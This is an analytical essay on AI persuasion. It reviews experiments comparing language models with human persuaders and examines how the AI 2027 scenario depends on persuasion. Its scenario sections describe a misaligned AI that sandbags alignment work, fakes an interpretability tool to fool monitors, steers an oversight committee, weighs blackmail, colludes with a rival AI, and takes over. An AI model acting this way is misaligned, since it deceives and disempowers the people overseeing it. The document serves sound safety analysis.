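# AI persuasion: the experimental evidence and the AI 2027 scenario

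## What counts as superhuman persuasion, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which a model tries to change people's minds about a political question or a conspiracy theory, or to persuade them to give to charity. Much of the public worry is about elections and advertising. AI safety researchers also worry that an AI system whose goals differ from those of its makers might keep its position by persuading the people who could switch it off.

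*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, turns that worry into a story. In its "race" ending, the fictional company OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a system with goals its makers did not intend. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, a superintelligence that wins the trust of officials and later of the public. Persuasion matters to the plot because humans could still shut Agent-5 down until about the end of 2027, so it has to keep them from wanting to.

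### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, broadly, means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. For example, a neighbour might persuade you to buy a heat pump by showing you her heating bills from before and after she bought one. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. A car salesman who keeps a couple in the showroom for three hours, then tells them the price lapses when they leave, may be telling the truth, but he is relying on their tiredness and fear of missing out. Deception means causing someone to believe something false in order to reach a goal. If the same salesman winds back the odometer, the buyers may reason well and still choose a bad car because they believe the false mileage.

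Writers disagree about whether persuasion includes manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasive AI, and counts misrepresenting information as manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broader definition fits the experiments better, because they measure how far an opinion moved, whether the argument was sound or invented.

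Deception is also harder to define for AI, because the word ordinarily implies intent and nobody has settled whether a language model has intentions. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, look at patterns of behaviour instead. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to promote some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) also sets mental states aside, and adds that the false belief must lead the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is therefore just mistaken, but it deceives users if its errors reliably push them towards whatever its training rewarded.

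An AI can deceive people without being eloquent. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. We would learn very little about this kind of deception from an experiment on how well a chatbot argues.

### Three claims in one word

"Superhuman" persuasion might mean that an AI persuades better than an average person, that it persuades better than the best human experts, or that it can persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. Each claim is much stronger than the one before, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

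The comparison with average people is the easiest to run. Researchers recruit members of the public, ask them to argue for a position, and test whether a model is more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hired 132 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Few such people have practice in changing a stranger's mind, so a model that beats them has shown little more than competence.

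Any comparison with experts depends heavily on who counts as one. The same team also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers with a median of roughly 10,000 career conversations behind them. These are strong opponents, but Hackenburg and colleagues concede that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might fare better. The canvassers were also working in typed chat, which is not where they learned to persuade. And an AI could outperform every expert yet change people's minds very little.

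In a box headed "Superpersuasion", *AI 2027* says it is "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". It adds that the plot would still hold together if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, although it depicts Agent-5 as much better than the very best.

They do not rule out irresistible arguments either. A footnote points to the AI Box experiment, a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI locked inside a computer and another plays the gatekeeper. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let it out. The gatekeeper only has to keep refusing, yet some gatekeepers have lost, which Kokotajlo and Lifland find amazing. This is weak evidence about AI, because both players are human and the footnote also mentions games that the AI player lost. But the games do suggest that a person's certainty that nobody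 could ever persuade him is unreliable.

The best-known forecast of superhuman persuasion does not separate these meanings. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported the post as a warning.

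The meaning of Altman's forecast depends on whom AI is being compared with. If he meant average people, the forecast was modest and an experiment with paid volunteers can check it. If he meant experts, it was bold, but researchers can still test it by recruiting good enough experts. If he meant persuasion without limit, no experiment yet run comes close to testing it. "Superhuman at general intelligence" is ambiguous in the same way, so even the order of the two events depends on how the reader defines the terms. The "strange outcomes" perhaps fit the limitless reading best, but it would also be strange for cheap software to out-argue professional campaigners.

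People still use "superhuman persuasion" to mean different things. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes Altman's post alongside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicts that many people, possibly including himself, will get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". Musk is describing AI that can win people over in a single exchange, which is close to unlimited persuasion. Tadepalli then calls current models superhuman at persuasion "on paper", citing studies in which they beat human experts by a few points on a rating scale.

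### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. Hackenburg and colleagues used a fairly typical version of it in their experiments on political attitudes.

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal for UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team averaged three questions on each proposal, which makes the measurement steadier than a single answer.
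2. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random. Chance spreads the stubborn, the well informed and the bored roughly evenly, so that a later difference between the groups should come from the persuasion and not from who happened to be in them.
3. The persuader goes to work. Here participant and persuader typed to each other for two to ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Other experiments use a static message, a single fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran both, setting 200-word messages by a model against live conversations.
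4. Participants answer the same questions again.
5. The researchers compare the second ratings with those of a control group, whose members had a control conversation, a chat with an AI about some neutral topic.

The control group is needed because ratings can change even without persuasion, as people reconsider or place the slider slightly differently the second time. If the average rating goes from 50 to 62 in the persuaded group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, persuasion accounts for 10 of the 12 points. Researchers call this a shift of 10 percentage points, or 10 pp, which can be misread as 10 per cent of people changing sides. The published estimates come from a statistical model that does the same subtraction but also adjusts for each person's first rating and for the issue, and takes into account that one persuader may hold many conversations.

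Someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a persuader may move the slider out of politeness. A control conversation cannot remove this bias, because the control group has no persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that some of the effect was still detectable months later, which is hard to attribute to politeness.

Two technical terms appear in nearly every result. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they cannot quietly pick the most favorable analysis afterwards.

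In this design, the AI "out-persuades" human experts if the people it talks to shift further, on average, than a separate group who talk to the experts. The AI and the experts never argue in front of the same listener, so even a comfortable win would not show how the AI does when a capable opponent can answer back, as opponents usually can in politics.

### What an average shift can hide

In an invented town, 1,000 voters must decide on a new tram line. Each votes yes if their support is above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. A chatbot talks to all of them, and average support rises by 10 points. Everyone could have moved 10 points, or one person in five could have moved 50 points while the rest did not move. The result of the vote depends on which of these happened and on where people started.

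| Every voter starts at | Everyone moves 10 points | One in five moves 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | All reach 55: 1,000 yes votes | 200 reach 95: 200 yes votes |
| 30 | All reach 40: no yes votes | 200 reach 80: 200 yes votes |

The same average shift can produce a unanimous yes vote, a heavy defeat or no support at all. Voters in real electorates start with many different views, which makes the outcome less extreme but no easier to predict from the average shift.

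Simon compares a real average shift of around 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer while still preferring white wine. The analogy fits a case where everyone moves a little, but the same average could also result from a few people moving a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues narrow the possibilities by also reporting how many initial opponents became supporters.

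In a small group, a small average shift in opinion can reverse a decision. In *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Suppose two of the six had rated the idea at 55 out of 100, and a good argument had lowered their ratings to 45. The vote would have gone 4–6, but the average shift across the ten members would have been only two points, which an experimenter might well report as a negligible effect.

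### What the measure leaves open

Participants usually give the second rating right after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. To measure that, researchers have to contact the same people again later. The 2025 study did so after one month and the 2026 study after five to ten months, by which time most of the effect had gone.

A change in someone's rating also doesn't show that they would act differently. Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated. One of their own experiments therefore gave participants a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. This is a better test because it involves real money, but only a pound is at stake. An official deciding whether to halt a national AI project has far more reason to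 check a claim, and colleagues to check it with, but short chats with volunteers can't show whether the official would actually check it.

These experiments also instruct the model to persuade, so the standard design doesn't measure how much a model shifts its users' opinions as a by-product of ordinary help. Accidental AI persuasion worries Sam Altman more than intentional takeover, according to the published summary of his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

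Participants might also not have listened without pay. Those in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour. Those in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests they didn't mind continuing. But they had already set the time aside for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues call the difficulty of getting people to listen perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Tadepalli bases much of his scepticism on the same point, arguing that voters, unlike people in experiments, mostly do not volunteer their attention. The objection is weaker against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day because it is good at helping them with their jobs.

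## How much does AI 2027 depend on persuasion?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people make a series of decisions between October 2027 and 2030 that each leave the AI with more power. Few of these decisions happen mainly because an AI persuaded someone. The table lists them in chronological order, with their causes in the last column. Most have several causes, so the main one comes first. *AI 2027* doesn't classify the decisions by cause itself.

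| When | What people decide | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Fear of China, argued by humans; thin evidence against Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | False and selected evidence; promised benefits; fear of China |
| November 2027 | The President turns down a pause treaty | Hope of beating China, voiced by OpenBrain's leaders |
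| December 2027 | Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 | Good advice; charm; favours; perhaps blackmail |
| 2028 | The military speeds up its use of Agent-5 | Argument about Chinese weapons; fear of China |
| 2028–2029 | The public accepts AI control of the economy | Material benefit; months without a disaster |
| 2029 | The US and China replace their AIs with a joint successor | Deception; relief at avoiding war |
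| 2030 | Governments let the successor expand into human areas | Money; earlier capture of government and media |

### The committee and the President

By the time of the October vote, a whistleblower has leaked a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The memo's evidence is circumstantial. Agent-4 did better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) when testers added random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes of its internal activity also suggested it was thinking about deception and takeover when its work gave it no reason to. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The CEO pretends to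 be neutral and proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring that lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

AI 2027 shows only humans arguing. Agent-4 helps its own case only by having hidden its goals well enough to leave room for doubt. In the slowdown ending, the same committee hears the same arguments but votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its members' own fears. AI 2027 therefore treats the vote as a decision that ten people could get right or wrong without any AI talking to them.

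Agent-5 arrives in November and can read the company's internal messages and email. It knows what evidence would make the committee call a halt, and makes sure that none appears. It also knows what evidence would make the committee trust it more, and quickly produces highly polished examples. These include the fake mind-reading tool and prototypes of what Agent-5 could do for power plants, weapons research and the company's lobbying in Washington.

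AI 2027 says that persuading the committee isn't particularly difficult, since the committee decided months ago that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. By the scenario's own dates, the vote was at most two months earlier, so the committee's confidence is more recent than "months ago" suggests. Still, persuading the members to keep a belief they already hold is much easier than changing their minds. They also keep the monitoring system running, which must feel prudent. But Agent-5 designed much of that system, and although people can still read all of the code, they can't understand it.

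In AI 2027, a single question settles the President's decision on whether to pause AI development. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' case that the AIs are misaligned, has offered unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when America is winning, and he nods. AI 2027 doesn't say that Agent-5 suggested this argument, and the executives had every reason to think of it themselves.

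Both decisions go against public opinion. The leak sets off a huge backlash and many legislators want to stop AI altogether, but the race continues. An AI that could move national polls by ten points would gain very little from doing so in the autumn of 2027, because only a small group of people makes the decisions.

### The adviser

From December, members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 over video through charismatic avatars. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. AI 2027 predicts that losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop while also being abandoned by your best friend. The laptop comparison describes advisory dependence, the influence an adviser gains when people rely on its competence and stop checking its advice, while the best-friend comparison is closer to charm.

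Some officials in the scenario refuse to use Agent-5. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that other people dismiss these officials as luddites or dinosaurs, and that rivals who use Agent-5 outcompete them. Agent-5 therefore doesn't have to persuade the holdouts. A senator who won't use it may lose her seat to somebody who will, which would make the Senate friendlier to Agent-5 without any senator changing her mind.

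Agent-5 uses its position gradually. When it gives advice, it plays down the arguments for anything that would hurt its interests. It also brokers favours by telling one politician what another wants and suggesting that they work together. It may blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add that humans still have nuclear weapons and a general advantage in physical capabilities. Agent-5 waits because it cares much more about reliability than speed.

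### The generals and the public

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that DeepCent's models are helping China arm itself. The threats it describes include advanced hypersonic missiles and a nuclear first strike planned with AI. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons to counter these threats. The commanders set aside their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment.

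This is the clearest case of argument in the ending, because Agent-5 makes a claim and people act on it. But the conditions are close to ideal, since the listeners already fear China and Agent-5 already advises most of the senior officials who might check the claim. AI 2027 also never says that the claim is false. In Beijing the Chinese AIs are making the same argument about America, and by 2029 both countries have large numbers of new weapons, so each warning has helped to make the other one true. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans.

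The public comes to accept Agent-5 mostly because life gets better. People lose their jobs, but the government, with Agent-5's help, manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. New medicines arrive every week. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that this is actually true, but people also come to trust Agent-5 in other respects where they shouldn't.

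The sceptics in AI 2027 are right but still lose. In the footnoted version of their argument, one person objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of the assumptions look flawed. The other answers that nothing bad has happened so far, finds the assumptions fine, gets bored and accuses him of grasping at straws. Agent-5 doesn't have to take part. It does win over some suspicious people in long conversations, where it is "so darn lovable and wise". This is about the only part of the story that resembles the chat experiments, and by then these people have no power to stop Agent-5.

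In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty for their governments. Its centrepiece is Consensus-1, a joint successor that is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity if they turned on it, and trust in them grows with each week that they don't. By 2030 Consensus-1 has little trouble getting permission to build in areas previously reserved for humans. AI 2027 attributes this to the trillions of dollars involved and "the total capture of government and media".

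AI 2027 never shows how the AIs gain control of the media. The closest it comes is a remark that, in December 2027, people in media, government and business can choose from a growing menu of software and small AIs designed by Agent-5. This is the largest gap in the scenario's account of how persuasion works. But the media's capture comes late, when the robot economy is already beyond human control, and a refusal would probably only have brought the biological weapons forward by a few months.

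### What the "Superpersuasion" box claims

AI 2027 includes a box on persuasion that begins with a sceptic who can't believe that typed text would hack his brain and make him betray his country. The authors answer, "Well, maybe!" They aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they leave it out of the story.

AI 2027 instead describes "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", done very well. Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else, and gives it faster. It also reacts to events sooner and predicts their outcomes better. Many important people believed a plausible story about why they should trust it before it even existed, and Agent-5 can produce arguments and evidence for that story at superhuman speed. The people in charge also have other worries, such as the opposition party, the voters, jobs and China.

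AI 2027 then claims that a typical corporate lobbyist's skill at "politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc." would be enough. It says that, if anything, it underestimates the power of superhuman persuasion, because its plot hardly uses it.

The claim is narrower than it sounds because it lowers only Agent-5's political skill. The imagined lobbyist still has 400,000 copies of itself, can build a fake interpretability tool that passes every test, and runs an economy better than any government has. No actual lobbyist could do what Agent-5 does in the story, and AI 2027 doesn't suggest that one could.

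### Would a lobbyist be enough?

The claim seems right for about half the table. The October vote doesn't require AI persuasion because humans make the arguments, and OpenBrain's executives deal with the President. The military step also looks like ordinary lobbying, in which a supplier warns of a foreign threat and offers to sell a defense against it. Asking for control of weapons is a much bigger request than asking to sell a missile, but fear of China would be the main reason to agree, whoever asked. The public would probably enjoy its new medicines and income even if Agent-5 were dull to talk to.

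The December step is harder to reconcile with the claim. AI 2027 says that officials value Agent-5 partly because it is better than they are at finding strategies to achieve their goals. Yet strategy is one of the skills that the box lowers to the level of a typical lobbyist. At that level, Agent-5 would still be an excellent analyst and a tireless assistant, but a senator would lose one of the main reasons to talk to it for hours a day. Perhaps the box is meant to lower only its skill at advancing its own agenda, in which case the step still works. The "best friend" half of the dependence also requires more charisma than most lobbyists have, though officials could depend heavily on Agent-5 without being fond of it.

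The November step raises a separate problem of reliability, because Agent-5 has to judge correctly, every time, what would alarm the committee. A typical lobbyist misreads a client now and then and loses an account, but people can still switch Agent-5 off, and they may do so if it misreads the committee even once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Agent-5 has to get through three stages before the end of 2027 (the committee, the President's decision and its first weeks as an adviser) and that a lobbyist's skill gives it a 90 per cent chance at each. If the chances are independent, it gets through all three about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with about 97 per cent if its chance at each stage is 99 per cent. So the story can happen even if Agent-5 is only as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist, as the authors say. But an AI that cares more about reliability than speed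 would not be happy with a one in four chance of discovery, and it might have to wait longer or ask for less.

Lobbyists also usually have opponents. In the race ending, nobody as capable as Agent-5 argues against it. The safety team is small, and the company ignores its memos. DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal with it. If one capable and trusted system had told the committee that the mind-reading tool was a fake, a typical lobbyist would have been in serious trouble, and even a brilliant one might not have got away with it.

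I would not say that persuasion is unimportant to the plot.

### Persuasion in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, genuine evidence changes minds. After the 6–4 vote to reassess, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They put the same questions about its past research to isolated copies. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but their lies about the details contradict each other. These contradictions are enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

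Its replacements are more honest and, before long, more persuasive. Tests in February 2028 show that Safer-3, given the resources of a state, could easily surpass the best human organisations at mass influence campaigns. AI 2027 gives the CIA as its example of such an organisation, so it is claiming that Safer-3 could outperform experts, which is a stronger claim than the race ending needs. The campaigns would also be cheaper, faster and harder to trace, but nobody launches one. Safer-3 spends its time on research and on advising the CEO and the President. When the President asks it for a way forward, it sets out several options, including a compromise with China, and he chooses to race.

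A presidential election is coming, and Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Members of the Oversight Committee back different candidates, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI, so none of them can get its help in secret. Some argue that the sitting government should at least be able to ask which policies the people want. Others point out that the same argument applies to its opponents. Both major parties get the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because a whistleblower might expose an unequal arrangement.

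By September each candidate can have the AI write speeches, and the opposition can get the same advice as the President on handling a crisis. The Vice President, who trailed badly in March, now leads by five points. AI 2027 attributes this to the treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and the release of more information. It implies that when both sides have equally persuasive AI, the effects roughly cancel out and voters judge the results, although the government had the AI's help in achieving them.

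This arrangement has a gap. In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its next model, Safer-4, with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. According to a footnote, the public doesn't know about these instructions, and no rival chatbot argues the other side. This is a covert influence campaign in the more hopeful of the two endings, and AI 2027 gives it only one sentence, though it warns readers that its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland also list AI persuasion among the questions that a society with superintelligence would have to settle, such as whether people may use it to convert their neighbours or to make sure that their children never lose their faith.

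China, meanwhile, goes through something like the race ending. Its leaders distrust DeepCent-2 at first, but it is superhuman at persuasion, gives them useful advice and produces a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats warn them, correctly, that it is probably misaligned, but the Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. The tests find no problem, and the Americans can only suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests. Having an honest superintelligence on the American side doesn't help much, because the Chinese have good reason to distrust its owners.

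### What critics and the authors have said since

Much of the criticism of AI 2027 concerns its timetable. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), for example, raises the possibility of slower progress. Objections to the political steps are less common. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports one from a conversation between friends. The argument is that power is mostly an efficient market, so anyone who finds a new way to grab it meets resistance. A computer system can be hacked from one minute to the next, but people notice strange events and adapt. The blogger replies that some historical figures did take over nations, so an AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them do the same.

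The reply shows that a takeover through politics is possible, which few people would deny. It is weaker evidence of how often such attempts work, because the would-be rulers who succeeded are better remembered than the many who failed. The objection fits the race ending only loosely. In that ending, society pushes back in October 2027 but is fairly content by 2028, because Agent-5 is careful to give people little to resist.

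The AI Futures Project has also published a scenario that relies more heavily on persuasion. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) imagines an Agent-5 secretly loyal to the company's CEO. He replaced an earlier draft's military coup with a gradual political rise. He reasoned that a superintelligence able to defeat the human military with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed.

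In a later comment, Kastner describes how the campaign might work. Agent-5 would nudge people all over the internet, using emotional triggers it had learned for each person, and the CEO could take credit for the benefits it seemed to bring. His evidence is that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions. This claim about mass persuasion needs much more support than a claim about lobbying a committee. He also mentions "mind-hacking" as a possibility, but left it out of the scenario.

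A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that such secret loyalty would multiply a company's odds of world dictatorship by more than about ten, so odds of one in a thousand would rise to about one in a hundred at most. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess because it rested on a hunch about how hard it is to shift political power by manipulating social media algorithms.

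AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also changes the competition in AI 2027, giving OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only a month behind. It revisits the assumption that the company would shut Agent-4 down on learning that it was misaligned. More rivals could make it even easier to persuade officials that stopping is too risky, but they could also give those officials another company's AI to ask for a second opinion.

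*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the team published in July 2026, addresses the race itself. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo", and the plan would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. It would also change the politics of the table above, where fear of China appears repeatedly. A committee that trusted the deal could switch off a suspicious AI without believing that it had just lost the race.

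## How did language models compare with people from 2023 to 2025?

### Written messages

The earliest tests compared short political messages written by language models with ones written by ordinary people. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three preregistered online experiments that Bai, Willer and colleagues ran with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated a policy, such as a carbon tax, a ban on smoking in public or a ban on assault weapons, before and after reading a short text. Some read a message about the policy by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models. Others read one by a member of the public, or an AI message that people had picked out of a batch. The control group read neutral text on an unrelated subject.

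The AI messages changed attitudes more than the neutral text did, and about as much as the messages from lay writers. Willer told Stanford University (2025) that this held "quite consistently" across the policies, but added that readers did not know who or what had written the message.

Two other early experiments tested GPT-3 against stronger competitors than lay writers. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) found that people rated GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages as more effective than those of a public health authority, and Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as professional propaganda. The vaccination result is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears, because a reader can rate a message as effective without changing her own mind.

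### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested live debate, which lets each side respond to objections, unlike a written message. Between December 2023 and February 2024 they recruited 820 Americans through Prolific. A computer assigned each participant a topic, a side to argue regardless of their own view, and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. The two had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. The 30 topics included whether to keep the penny in circulation and whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

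In some debates the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. There were four conditions (human or AI opponent, with or without this personal information). Each had 150 debates, except the one with human opponents who received the information, which had 110. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

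GPT-4 did best when it had personal facts about its opponents, who then had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing with it more after the debate than people who debated another human. The 95% confidence interval ran from 26.3% to 161.4%, so the true advantage could be fairly small or very large. Without the personal facts, the advantage fell to 21.3% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Having the same facts gave human debaters no detectable benefit.

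The version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025 is better known for another number, that GPT-4, when given personal facts, was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of minds or won 64% of its debates, though people often read it in one of those ways.

The 64% figure expresses the 81.7% increase in odds as a probability. Raising even odds of 1 to 1 by 81.7% gives 1.817 to 1, which is a probability of 1.817 / 2.817, or about 64%. This probability applies to two people who start with the same opinion, one of whom debates GPT-4 while the other debates a human. If they finish at different points on the scale, there is roughly a 64% chance that the one who debated GPT-4 moved further towards her opponent's side. The figure excludes pairs who finish at the same point, which will be common on a five-point scale.

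Suppose we compare a hypothetical 100 such pairs and 50 are tied. Of the other 50, GPT-4 is more persuasive in 32 and the human in 18. GPT-4 was more persuasive in only 32% of all the pairs, but the published figure, which excludes ties, would still be 64%. That figure also doesn't show how much anyone's opinion changed, since a one-step change on the scale counts the same as a four-step change.

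### Conspiracy beliefs

A surprising result came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which didn't compare AI with people. Many psychologists had argued that believers resist evidence because conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the evidence believers had been shown was too general. A believer often knows far more about his theory than the person arguing with him, and a standard leaflet may not mention the details that convinced him.

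Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received the description and rating, with instructions to persuade the participant not to believe the theory. The two then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

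Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The reported reduction of "about 20%" is relative to where people began, so a believer who started at 80 would typically end up near 64. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. That is a large share for such a short conversation, but nearly three quarters still leaned towards believing. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist, made this objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* and added that the needs behind the belief remain.

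Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Belief also fell among people who might be expected to resist persuasion. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 US election, or something similar, fell by 10.6 points. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the drop was a smaller 5.8 points, and that estimate was much less certain.

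*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, and an error in the code that merged the data had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026 that cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. The point estimates above come from the original analysis and may shift a little.

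I am less worried about the original result because other researchers have found the same thing. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, reports a reduction with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people that varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

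No one knows how well a person would have done in the AI's place. A patient friend who had read everything about the theory might have done just as well, but few believers have a friend like that. The AI also had the better evidence in most of these arguments, which helps any persuader. Later experiments have tested models that argue for conspiracy theories instead.

### Paid persuaders

Salvi's human debaters earned the same fee whether or not they convinced anyone, so perhaps they did not try very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders money for success. An earlier version, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author, had the unqualified claim that language models "are more persuasive" in its title. The new title, with its "When", describes the results better.

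The experiment was a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, covering general knowledge, illusions and forecasts. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. Those who chatted knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

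Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time and the answer that a human wanted 59.9% of the time. This makes both persuaders look stronger than they were, because people often choose the right answer without any help. The effect on accuracy is more informative:

| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
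|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. From that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth, while humans raised it by 7.8. When arguing for a falsehood, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and humans lowered it by 7.8. Claude's effect may have been larger for falsehoods partly because people who already know most of the answers have more room to get worse than to improve.

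Claude was about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question but lost roughly one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker saw through one of these attempts and stayed confident in the right answer, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human persuader made no noticeable difference. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves some caution, but it supports AI 2027's picture of an Agent-5 that must avoid being caught.

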